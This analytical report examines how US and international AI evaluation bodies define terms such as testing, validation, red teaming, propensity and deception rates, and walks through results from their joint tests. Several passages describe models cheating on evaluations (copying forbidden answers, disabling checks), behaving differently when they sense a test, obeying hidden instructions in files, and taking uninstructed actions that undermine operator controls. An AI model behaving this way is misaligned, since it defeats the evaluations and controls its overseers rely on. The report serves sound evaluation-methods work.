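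TechNet comes closer to addressing alignment than the Chamber does. It asks for guidance on evaluating the "goal alignment" of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and on checking that an agent keeps to its intended objectives under adversarial pressure. It defines neither. The second check is mostly about attackers who divert an agent from its objectives, so an agent that pursued the wrong objective without any pressure could pass it.

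### How far the outline has got

NIST created the zero drafts to speed up standardization, but each text still has to go through several stages. After the outline, NIST proposes a full draft, revises it in response to further comments, and submits the result to a standards organization. The TEVV text will go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it, before any ballot on its definitions. NIST expects to have no more influence by then than an ordinary contributor to a national body, so a definition could still change even if every American commenter approved of it.

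As of 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV text as a draft outline, more than ten months after comments on the outline closed. Another zero draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, became a full public draft that month. NIST had also considered a zero draft on "maps of concepts and terminology" for the design of AI systems but left it out of the pilot.

Work on the TEVV zero draft may speed up. NIST assigned the draft to one of six task groups when it renamed and expanded its AI consortium in May 2026. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

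### AI 800-2 and its glossary

CAISI released the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. It groups its practices under three headings: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft comes with a glossary, and CAISI asked commenters which other common terms it should define and which terms the field should use "in a standardized manner".

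The draft is mainly about capabilities, but CAISI adds that many of the practices also apply to "other behavioral properties of models (e.g. robustness)", in a sentence quoted in Princeton University's comment. The glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances, a definition taken from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness. NIST's ARIA report bases its term "contextual robustness" on the same definition.

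NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its January draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) still linked to the draft. NIST has finished a companion on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. It separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's score on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its expected score on the wider range of questions they represent. NIST illustrated the method with data from 22 models on three benchmarks. The distinction would also help readers interpret a deception rate. A rate of 2% in 1,000 transcripts describes those transcripts, but predicts what other users will encounter only if their conversations are similar.

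### Requests to measure more than capability

The Princeton researchers argue that CAISI should treat reliability as an evaluation objective in its own right. They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much damage its failures do.

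Consistency shows most clearly why accuracy is not enough. Take two agents that each complete 70% of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task, every time. If an evaluator runs all the tasks five times, both agents will average about 70%. But the first will succeed on 70 tasks in all five runs, and the second on only about 17, because

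$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

A company could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it fails. It could do nothing similar with the second.

The researchers base their comment on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Errors in one benchmark also distorted the results. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was justifiably confident in its correct solution looked overconfident. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent once the researchers removed the known errors.

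Reliability in this sense overlaps with alignment but does not replace it. An agent that misled customers the same way every time would score well on consistency. Only the safety measure might catch it, because evaluators check the agent's actions against a list of constraints, but the agent would still pass if the list didn't include misleading statements.

Civil rights groups object that the draft omits discrimination from the objectives of an evaluation. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance signed with 17 other organizations, asks CAISI to add it. NFHA had applied the draft to language models that recommend houses, to see whether they steered buyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because an evaluator can follow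 every later practice correctly and still miss the harm.

NFHA wants the guidance to name discriminatory outputs as a category of "worst-case behavior" that evaluators must assess in fields where civil rights law applies. Its letter comes fairly close to an operational definition, describing disparate treatment as different outputs for identical inputs across protected classes. But the Princeton findings complicate this, because the same agent often produces different outcomes for the same task under identical conditions. A scorer who compared one answer for a Black buyer with one for a white buyer could mistake ordinary variation for discrimination, or miss a real pattern. The scorer would need to repeat each request many times and show that the difference between groups was larger than the difference between repeats.

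One response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to treat behavior as its own domain, with "behavioral safety" as an objective separate from capability and security. Its examples are an agent that mishandles a user in crisis when it should defer to a human, one that exceeds its authority, and one that fails to disclose that it is not human. The last is a kind of deception by omission. But The Box Commons does not define behavioral safety clearly enough for a scorer to know what falls outside it. The group also has an interest in the proposal, since it promotes independent credentials for agents that meet behavioral standards.

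Participants in this exchange use "behavioral" inconsistently. CAISI applies it to robustness, meaning how well a system maintains its performance. The Box Commons applies it to conduct toward users and operators. Hugging Face uses "behavioral" assessment for studies of deployed systems in changing conditions, whatever those studies measure. If NIST added a section on "behavioral evaluation" without defining the term, each of the three could think NIST had accepted its proposal.

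### Cheating as a measurement fault

CAISI has dealt with one questionable behavior in its own work, cheating on evaluations of agents, but mainly because it spoils test results. Its research blog describes a December write-up on how models can do this. Roughly, a model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing what the evaluator meant to test, for example by finding a published answer.

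In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives an agent 100 programming tasks, and the scoring software marks 60 as solved. The transcripts show that in nine of the 60, the agent copied the answer from a file it was not allowed to open. To measure how well the agent programs, the evaluator could reasonably count the nine as failures, which gives 51 out of 100, or 51%, or drop them from the sample, which gives 51 out of 91, or 56%. To measure how often the agent breaks rules, the evaluator would report the nine cases as a rate of 9%.

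The same transcripts therefore give a capability score and some evidence for a propensity score. If evaluators treat cheating only as a fault, they will fix the task, run it again and publish a corrected capability score, and readers may never learn about the nine cases. Later guidance treats some agent behavior as a problem in itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two US security agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards.

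### The same four words again

In August 2026, NIST again asked the public what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean. The question is the first request in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announced NIST AI 200-2. The request suggests that NIST did not consider the 2025 definitions settled, though it may just have been thorough. Comments closed on 6 October 2026.

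The new draft also adds its own vocabulary. An organization follows a four-stage method to build a "TEVV-Athlon", in which AI systems go through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organization wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". As with the risk-based method in the ISO/IEC testing document, each organization decides what to count, so two organizations' rates may not be comparable.

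NIST's newest drafts are more specific, but they deal with security and dangerous capabilities. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on agents, and its stated aim is a "common language". On 24 November, NIST opened comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires agencies to use for AI. "Uplift" is the help a model gives users beyond what they already know, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

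Uplift also needs a careful definition. FedScoop reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI under its newest name. Scale's research lead says the aim is to find out how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the published results give the models' accuracy, which was about 50% in general and 67% for the best model. Accuracy is evidence of how useful the models' answers might be, but to measure uplift directly, researchers would also need to know how well novices do without the model and how much they improve with it.

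### What NIST has done with the comments

NIST has not published a point-by-point reply to the comments on the TEVV outline. It promised to consider them for the first full draft, which it had not released by the end of July 2026. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although they may become public under disclosure rules. NIST has said only that it may release the comments on AI 200-2.

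The letters on AI 800-2 from Princeton, NFHA and The Box Commons are available because the commenters posted them. Organizations that want publicity for a position are more likely to do this, so the public letters may not be typical. An AI developer could have sent CAISI detailed objections to the glossary without anyone outside NIST knowing. Most of the public commenters also recommend the kind of work they already do; Princeton's researchers offer their own reliability metrics, and the Forum offers its own technical reports. Their recommendations may still be right, but seven public letters, two of which make nearly identical requests, are not much evidence of what the field as a whole would accept.

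Outsiders may find the next stage harder to follow. Organizations that join NIST's consortium, which now includes the TEVV task group, agree to limit their public statements about it to a fixed description, and they must send NIST any outside article for clearance. The first full TEVV draft will therefore be the best evidence of which comments had an effect. Readers should easily be able to check whether the draft defines "model" and "system", as the Forum asked, and whether "red teaming" has moved out of the appendix.

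## What the institutes agreed on paper and learned from joint tests

NIST also works on evaluation methods with other governments through CAISI, which takes part in the Network. The Network's members published a short statement of agreement in February 2026 and a longer guidance document in July, both mostly about how to run and report an evaluation. They have also run three rounds of joint tests since late 2024. The tests reveal more about disputed words than the documents do, because people had to apply written criteria to real answers and could see where their scores differed.

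### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

The February statement followed a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members talked with researchers and AI companies. UK AISI lists eight areas of consensus, which fall into three groups.

| What they govern | What members agreed evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Planning | State what the evaluation is for before starting; match the settings to that purpose, whether best-case or realistic performance |
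| Running the test | Check quality, for example by reading transcripts; make sure results are robust and hold outside the test; consider different languages and cultures |
| Reporting | Give enough detail for others to repeat the work; describe each evaluation separately; make the main findings clear to non-specialists |

None of the eight names or defines a behavior, so the two invented laboratories could follow them all without agreeing on a deception rate.

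The open questions were about method too. Members and companies had not settled:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the characteristic it measures could lead to real harm
- what to measure first when money, people and time are short
- what to publish and what to keep back
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it

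The question about risk models could matter a lot for alignment behaviors. If an evaluator had to explain how deception by an insurance chatbot would harm customers, they would notice that an omission can lead a customer to buy the wrong policy as easily as a lie can. That is a reason to count omissions as deception. But some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure a risk, and public benchmarks often don't.

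The agreement was also fairly loose. The US announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), calls it a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, while UK AISI presents it as a consensus on AI evaluations in general.

Since then, individual members have written their own posts on the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists one from Singapore on testing systems, one from France on priorities and one from Canada on what to share. The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, would help most with disputed behaviors. In it, the Canadian institute asks evaluators to disclose the rubric they gave human scorers, or the prompt and model version if a language model did the scoring. It also mentions alignment,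 alongside capabilities and safeguards, as something an evaluation may assess, but does not define the word.

ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Intervals are useful for capability scores, but they could make a difference in definitions look like a difference between models. With 1,000 transcripts each, Laboratory A's interval would be about 1.3% to 3.1% and Laboratory B's about 6.5% to 9.8%. The intervals do not overlap, so a reader who did not check the definitions would conclude that one model was clearly more honest.

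### What the July 2026 guidance defines

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators who use existing test sets and score the answers automatically. Its glossary has 27 entries, nearly all for parts of the test procedure, such as "test items", "trials", "rubrics" and "inference settings". The clearest exception is "refusals", which the Network defines as cases in which a language model refuses a task "due to safeguards". This definition is awkward to apply because a scorer sees only the reply and has to guess why the model refused. For example, a model may decline a harmless request because it misread the request.

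The guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, red teaming, evaluations of agents, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. The Network defines each of the four kinds of evaluation in one sentence and says it may address them in future publications. Its definition of a propensity evaluation is the usual one. It defines red teaming as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities", which is broader than the prompt-only sense in SC 42's proposal for Part 8. The Network refers readers to fuller guidance elsewhere on agents and uplift studies, but offers only the definition for propensity evaluations. Tests of deception belong to that category, but the document does not mention deception or explain how to measure any propensity.

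A section on debugging does cover two questionable behaviors. A model may cheat, for example by disabling the checks that its code would fail. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. The Network treats both as threats to the validity of a score, as CAISI does with cheating. The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Researchers are still working out how to measure unspoken awareness.

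Evaluation awareness is probably a more serious problem for propensity tests than for capability tests. A model that recognizes a deception test can pass by being honest until the test is over, but recognizing a mathematics test doesn't spare it from having to solve the problems to score well.

### "Evaluation", "benchmark" and "elicitation"

The Network calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes in a footnote that others call it a "benchmark". In its glossary, it calls a set of evaluations a "testing run". The glossary has no entry for "benchmark", although the Network often uses the word for public test sets.

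The difference could matter in a contract or regulation. If a regulator required two evaluations before release, a developer who followed the Network's usage could comply by running two sets of multiple-choice questions. Under NIST's usage, the developer would have to judge the model against a set of criteria twice, each time by a documented method.

The Network says its term "capability elicitation" describes the same process that NIST's draft on benchmarks calls "performance optimisation". For a mathematics test, both terms suggest looking for prompts that raise the score. But for a deception test, an evaluator trying to optimize performance might look for prompts that make the model more honest, while one trying to elicit deception would look for prompts that make it lie.

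The Network also changed how it used "elicitation". In February, members used the term for testing a model's best-case performance. In July, they wrote that it means looking for a level of performance relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which is not always the upper limit.

### One deception test in two vocabularies

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a sales assistant deceives customers, and uses an existing set of 200 scenarios. The assistant goes through each scenario three times, which produces 600 transcripts. A language model scores them against written criteria and marks 30 as deceptive. The company that ordered the work has set a limit of 4%.

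The Network calls the 200 scenarios an *evaluation*, each scenario a *test item*, and each attempt at one a *trial*. Deception is the *measurement construct*. The written criteria are a *rubric*, and the model that applies them is an *LLM-as-a-judge*. If the evaluator also ran a set of biology questions, the two sets together would be a *testing run*. The glossary has no term for the last step, comparing the result with the company's limit.

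In NIST's outline, the *evaluation* is the whole exercise, including that last step. Running the scenarios and counting the deceptive transcripts is *testing*, provided the evaluator specified the procedure strictly enough for someone else to repeat it. Comparing the result with the 4% limit is *verification*, because the limit is part of the company's specifications. *Validation* would be checking whether the assistant meets the requirements of its intended use, such as helping customers choose a product.

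The Network uses "validation" more loosely, for checking that a test set suits its objective, that an automatic scorer agrees with people, and that the evaluation's settings are correct. A report that the assistant's evaluation "passed validation" could therefore mean either that the assistant suits its customers or that the test set suits its purpose.

Neither vocabulary determines how to turn the 30 transcripts into a rate. Suppose they come from 18 scenarios, each run three times. The assistant deceived the customer in all three runs of six scenarios, and in one run of each of the other twelve.

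| Rule | Count | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all transcripts | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Scenarios with deception in at least one trial | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Scenarios with deception in at least two trials | 6 of 200 | 3% |

The assistant stays within the company's limit only under the last rule. The Network leaves such choices to evaluators, but warns that they affect what a test measures and asks evaluators to document them.

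Adjusting the prompts would make the result less precise. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. That would leave 40 to 60 scenarios, so a single scenario could change a scenario-based rate by about two percentage points.

### The first joint test, with an answer key

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. They described the exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a paper from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called. They wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model, so they did not mind that capable models already scored near the top on two of the benchmarks.

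One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but Singapore's first result was 89.9% and the American one was 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer. Because they agreed on which answers were right, they only had to fix the software. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and the British score was 94.8%.

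The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They describe it as a test of the model's "propensity" to hallucinate, meaning to give realistic but incorrect answers. Each team wrote its own instructions.

| Institute | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
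| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

An F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These scores are hard to interpret as measurements of a propensity. A single F1 score for the whole test combines reading skill with the tendency to make up answers, so it does not show how often the model invented something. The American team had also spent extra time tuning its prompts to raise the score. If the prompts discouraged guessing, the result would understate how often the model makes things up for users who write ordinary prompts.

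### The second joint test, with judgments about harm

The second exercise required much more judgment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third language model and human annotators both judged whether each reply was acceptable, and the human judgment counted when the two disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable.

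The human annotators and the judge model disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge model accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

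The privacy criterion said that a reply must not "endorse, enable or encourage" the disclosure of private information, which left room for interpretation. Canadian annotators who reviewed the Cantonese replies found that the judge model accepted replies that encouraged disclosure as long as they gave no detailed steps, so in effect it did not apply the "encourage" part of the criterion.

"Refusal" was also difficult to apply consistently. Vij and colleagues define the refusal rate as the share of replies in which a model explicitly refuses. But some Cantonese replies offered a harmless alternative without declining, or advised the user not to go ahead. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid direct refusals, which the researchers attribute to politeness in those cultures. Counting only explicit refusals would make a model look more compliant in those languages even if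 it gave no more harmful information.

The annotators' location also affected their judgments, because they assessed the Cantonese replies in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer described a misuse of AI. A shared definition that depends on what is illegal would produce different scores in different countries.

The participants recognized the problem early. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary for the Paris summit, they called for better rubrics and definitions, although they had already used detailed guides and discussed the criteria thoroughly. Even simple units were counted inconsistently. The summary mentions tests of more than 130,000 cybersecurity "prompts", but a footnote gives 13,000 prompts, each run ten times.

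### The third joint test, with agents

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published its results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and lists the same nine participants as in the second exercise. The United States is not among them, though the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

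One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%. The two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the language.

What counted as a pass depended on the kind of task:

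- If the request was malicious, only an outright refusal passed.
- If an ordinary request led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, the agent had to avoid carrying them out. Refusing the ordinary request was a fail.
- If an ordinary request was unclear or risky, asking for clarification passed and refusing did not.

The same action could pass on one task and fail on another. When agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, human annotators failed them for partial compliance, while some judge models passed them because the agents had not completed the harmful act. The score also depended on whether a task was malicious, and people did not always agree on that. For example, they disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

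The pass rate also mixed safety with ability. On the unclear tasks, an agent that could not operate its tools received a fail, even if it had done nothing dangerous. For tasks that fit none of the categories, annotators could enter "NA", and some did so more readily than others. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks, so each NA lowers it as much as a failure does. If an annotator records 70 passes, 62 failures and 24 NAs, the pass rate is 70 out of 156, or 45%. Without the NAs, it would be 70 out of 132, or 53%.

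The wording of the instructions to the judge models also affected their labels. The first version described only failures, and the judge models labeled some successful outcomes as failures. The testers rewrote it to define passes too. The French institute tried a shorter version that did not ask the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

The French team also proposed "uplift" metrics, such as the share of malicious tasks that an agent carries out completely. In the July 2026 guidance, the Network uses "uplift" in the more usual sense of help to a person. An agent that completes every malicious task could still give little uplift in that sense if its user could easily have done the tasks without it.

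The other half of the exercise tested two different models on cybersecurity. The testers varied the prompts, the tools and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the standard prompt, one model solved 67.5% of tasks on the Intercode benchmark but 10.5% on the harder Cybench. Both measure cybersecurity capability, so readers would learn very little from a report that gave a "cyber capability score" without naming the benchmark.

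The definition of success mattered nearly as much. The other model solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others. Its score is therefore 57 percentage points higher if one success is enough to count a task as solved than if the model has to succeed every time. In another case, the prompt referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

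### Whether any of the exercises tested a propensity

None of the three exercises was designed to measure deception of users, sycophancy or resistance to shutdown. Some of the fraud tasks involved deceiving other people, for instance through phishing, but an agent that does this on request is doing what its user wants, unlike one that lies to its user.

Under the Network's later definition, all three exercises included propensity evaluations, because they measured how likely models were to invent answers, give harmful information or carry out fraud. But Vij and colleagues call theirs a test of "safeguard effectiveness", and Seah and colleagues write about how safe models are as agents. The July 2026 guidance also classes refusal testing as a kind of red teaming. Three evaluators could therefore run the same test of how often a model refuses and classify it differently, as a test of propensity,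 a test of safeguards or red teaming.

Of the topics that all three exercises examined, hallucination comes closest to being an alignment behavior. Each exercise described it differently, and the third used two descriptions.

| Exercise | What counts as hallucination |
|---|---|
| First | Realistic but incorrect answers |
| Second | An example of edge cases for annotators to flag, alongside off-topic and meaningless replies |
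| Third, fraud and leaks | Invented content, including made-up tool names or task details |
| Third, cybersecurity | "factually incorrect, misleading, or unjustified information" |

The cybersecurity description is broad enough to include a deliberate lie. An evaluator who used it could report deception as a hallucination, and a reader would probably take it for an honest mistake.

The third exercise also produced two definitions precise enough for software to apply. An agent showed "repetitive action" if it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. It showed "stagnant reasoning" if consecutive steps of its written reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. For two sets of words A and B, this is

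$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two steps contain ten different words in total and share eight of them, the similarity is 80% and the agent's reasoning counts as stagnant. One model showed stagnant reasoning in 55.3% of samples and the other in 3.6%. Another institute could apply the same rule to the same logs and get the same figures. Deception is harder to define this way, because it depends on what information the model had.

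The testers also saw signs of evaluation awareness. In English, one agent seemed to know it was in a simulation in at least two runs, and the other in at least five. In one task, an agent created a fake identity for a Social Security application, then described the work as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. The agent may have been less careful because it thought nobody would be harmed. A test that an agent recognizes could therefore overstate a dangerous tendency as well as hide one.

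### New definitions for agents since July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI announced that the Network would work on further best practices, especially for agents. The Network does not appear to have published any since then, or to have run a fourth joint exercise. One member has defined some terms on its own. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued incident practices that introduce the term "SI control incident" for "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). They define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

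The US definition of a control incident excludes some behavior that the Network's third exercise counted as a failure. In the joint exercise, an agent would fail the task if it opened a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger and obeyed. Under the US definition, obeying would not in itself be a control incident, because the agent acted on an instruction, even though the instruction came from an attacker. Sending the money with no instruction from anyone would be a control incident. Both approaches make sense, since the exercise measured whether agents resist attacks and the US agencies wanted to isolate cases in which the agent itself departs from its task. But counts of control incidents and failed tasks would not be comparable. Evaluators would also need a rule for which actions are "significant".

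According to ExecutiveGov, members of a task group in NIST's consortium gave feedback on the practices. If the Network writes its own guidance on agents, its other members will have to decide whether to adopt the American terms.

### How far joint work is evidence of agreement

The Network's documents are good evidence that its members accept certain advice about method, but weaker evidence that they share terminology. Members could agree to the July text and keep their own usage, and the footnote on "evaluation" allows for this. The document also does not show whether developers use its terms.

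The joint tests are better evidence of whether a definition works, because they produced countable disagreements. But most of the published disagreement rates from the second and third exercises compare human annotators with a judge model. They don't show how often two institutes would disagree about the same reply, because the institutes largely divided the languages among themselves and each annotated between one and three. A shared definition of deception would need several institutes to score the same transcripts without seeing one another's answers. The third exercise came closer to this when Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English results.

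Even if the institutes' results agreed closely, they would apply only to the conditions of the test. The third exercise relied on simulated tools, and its results on fraud and leaks came from a single run for each model and language. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn that results at one level may not carry over to another. They cite a trial in which software developers unexpectedly took longer to finish their work when they used AI agents. Similarly, ten institutes could agree on how often an agent deceives users in a simulation and still not know how often it does so in real use.

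## What the Frontier Model Forum's briefs classify

The Network's institutes test models that companies build, and six of those companies make up the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's briefs divide tests of dangerous capabilities into fairly detailed categories, especially in biology. They also mention deception and misalignment but have no category for how often a model deceives its users.

### How the Forum settles on its terms

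The Forum mostly consults the people who run the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, said that the Forum's series on evaluations would draw on interviews and workshops with safety experts from member firms, and on outside researchers "where possible". For its general taxonomy of December 2024, the Forum used public literature and its members' own experts. For a biological taxonomy published the same day, it also consulted outside specialists in AI and biology. The Forum publishes its work on safety frameworks after "careful review", according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*.

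The Forum's briefs do not go through a public ballot like the one on an ISO standard, so readers cannot tell from the published text whether all six companies wanted a definition or, for example, four wanted it and two did not mind enough to object.

The members' experts know how their companies test models, so the briefs are probably a good guide to common practice. The method works less well for behaviors that members test in different ways or have barely begun to test, because there is little common practice to describe.

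The Forum openly presents its terms as provisional. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs in September 2026, four of them with titles that begin with "Preliminary". One of the four is the general taxonomy, and the list included no revised edition of it 21 months after its publication.

### Three methods and three objectives

The Frontier Model Forum says it wrote the general taxonomy because evaluations of frontier models differ in their methods, purpose and terminology. The taxonomy covers only safety evaluations done before release. It excludes commercial evaluations, which mostly measure performance, and evaluations after release, which focus on effects on users.

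The Forum sorts each evaluation twice, once by method and once by objective. It names three methods:

- **Benchmark evaluations** quantify a model's capabilities against standardized criteria, so that evaluators can compare results over time and across models. They are usually automated.
- **Red-teaming exercises** look for flaws and vulnerabilities, often by simulating an attack or a deliberate misuse. Human experts often carry them out.
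- **Controlled trials** compare people who have access to a model with people who don't.

The objectives describe what the evaluator wants to find out.

| Objective | What the evaluator wants to know | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability | The upper limit of a potentially harmful capability before guardrails | Fine-tuning, prompts and added software |
| Safeguard | How much harmful capability remains with guardrails in place | Mostly prompts |
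| Uplift | How much the model helps people carry out a harmful task | A controlled trial |

The Forum wants evaluators to assess "maximal" capability by assuming a specific attacker, such as someone who steals a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources. Two evaluators who assumed different attackers could therefore report different maximum capabilities for the same model. The Network made a similar adjustment in July 2026, when it broadened "elicitation" to cover more than best-case performance.

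The Forum is less consistent about "red teaming". Its general taxonomy defines the term as a structured effort to find flaws, a definition taken from a US executive order of October 2023. Its biological taxonomy describes red-teaming exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". A program that sent 5,000 fixed attack prompts to a model would meet the first definition but probably not the second, because nobody adapts the attack to the model's replies.

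Organizations also differ in how they classify tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In the biological taxonomy, the Forum gives refusal testing as an example of a benchmark evaluation, while the Network classes it as a kind of red teaming. A regulator who required both a benchmark and a red-teaming exercise could therefore receive two refusal tests, one labeled according to the Forum's classification and the other according to the Network's.

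### Where a deception test would go

A test for deception fits the Forum's categories of method better than its categories of objective. A fixed set of sales conversations would count as a benchmark, and having a tester pose as a gullible customer would count as red teaming.

In an invented case, an evaluator tells a model without guardrails to mislead 100 simulated buyers about a used car, and 70 of them believe it. The 70% is a result about maximal capability. The evaluator then reads 100 ordinary sales conversations in which nobody asked for deception, and finds that the model misled the buyer in two. The 2% is a propensity, and none of the three objectives quite covers it:

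- It does not show the upper limit of what the model can do.
- It might pass for a safeguard result if the guardrails were on, but the Forum defines safeguard evaluations by the harmful capabilities that remain.
- It is not uplift, because no person was trying to do harm.

The same distinction applies to sabotage. If an evaluator tells a coding agent to get a flaw past a human reviewer, the agent's success rate measures a capability. The taxonomy has no objective for measuring how often the agent does this without being told to.

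The Forum presents the objectives as examples, which leaves room for others. Its definition of a safety evaluation covers "capabilities or behaviors", so measuring how often a model deceives would count as one, though the evaluator would have to invent a name for its objective.

The Forum's July 2024 brief already contained some of what a new category would need. It asks evaluators to test intended use as well as attacks, because testing only attacks misses risks that arise when nobody means harm. It also distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk, and gives harmful bias as an example of absolute risk, since whether a system shows the bias at all can matter more than how it compares with the alternatives. Deception seems similar, because a user whose assistant lies about a contract is not much helped by learning that other assistants lie as often.

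### Four domains and six steps in biology

In the biological taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum keeps the three methods and adds a second dimension, the domain that the evaluator examines:

- **Scientific knowledge** is general knowledge of facts and concepts, including biological ones.
- **Scientific reasoning** covers research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure.
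- **Hazardous biological knowledge** is the detailed knowledge that someone would need for a particular step toward a biological threat.
- **Automated processes** are steps that a model carries out itself, rather than explaining them to a person.

The third domain has six subdivisions, one for each stage of a threat: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. The Forum adapted them from earlier research and existing practice, including a similar five-step division by OpenAI. The subdivisions let a reader distinguish a model that can only discuss the history of such weapons from one that can help with laboratory work.

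The Forum continued to publish on biology after 2024. In 2025 it issued a brief on reporting tiers for AI-bio safety evaluations in March, one on biosafety thresholds in May, and a taxonomy of ways to reduce misuse in July. Five of the 18 issue briefs on its list have biology in their titles. None of the 18 briefs or the Forum's five technical reports has deception, misalignment, loss of control or propensity in its title.

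### From test results to a judgment about risk

An evaluator who knows that a model scored 60% on a biology benchmark still has to decide whether the model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to make that decision, which the Forum says are common among developers.

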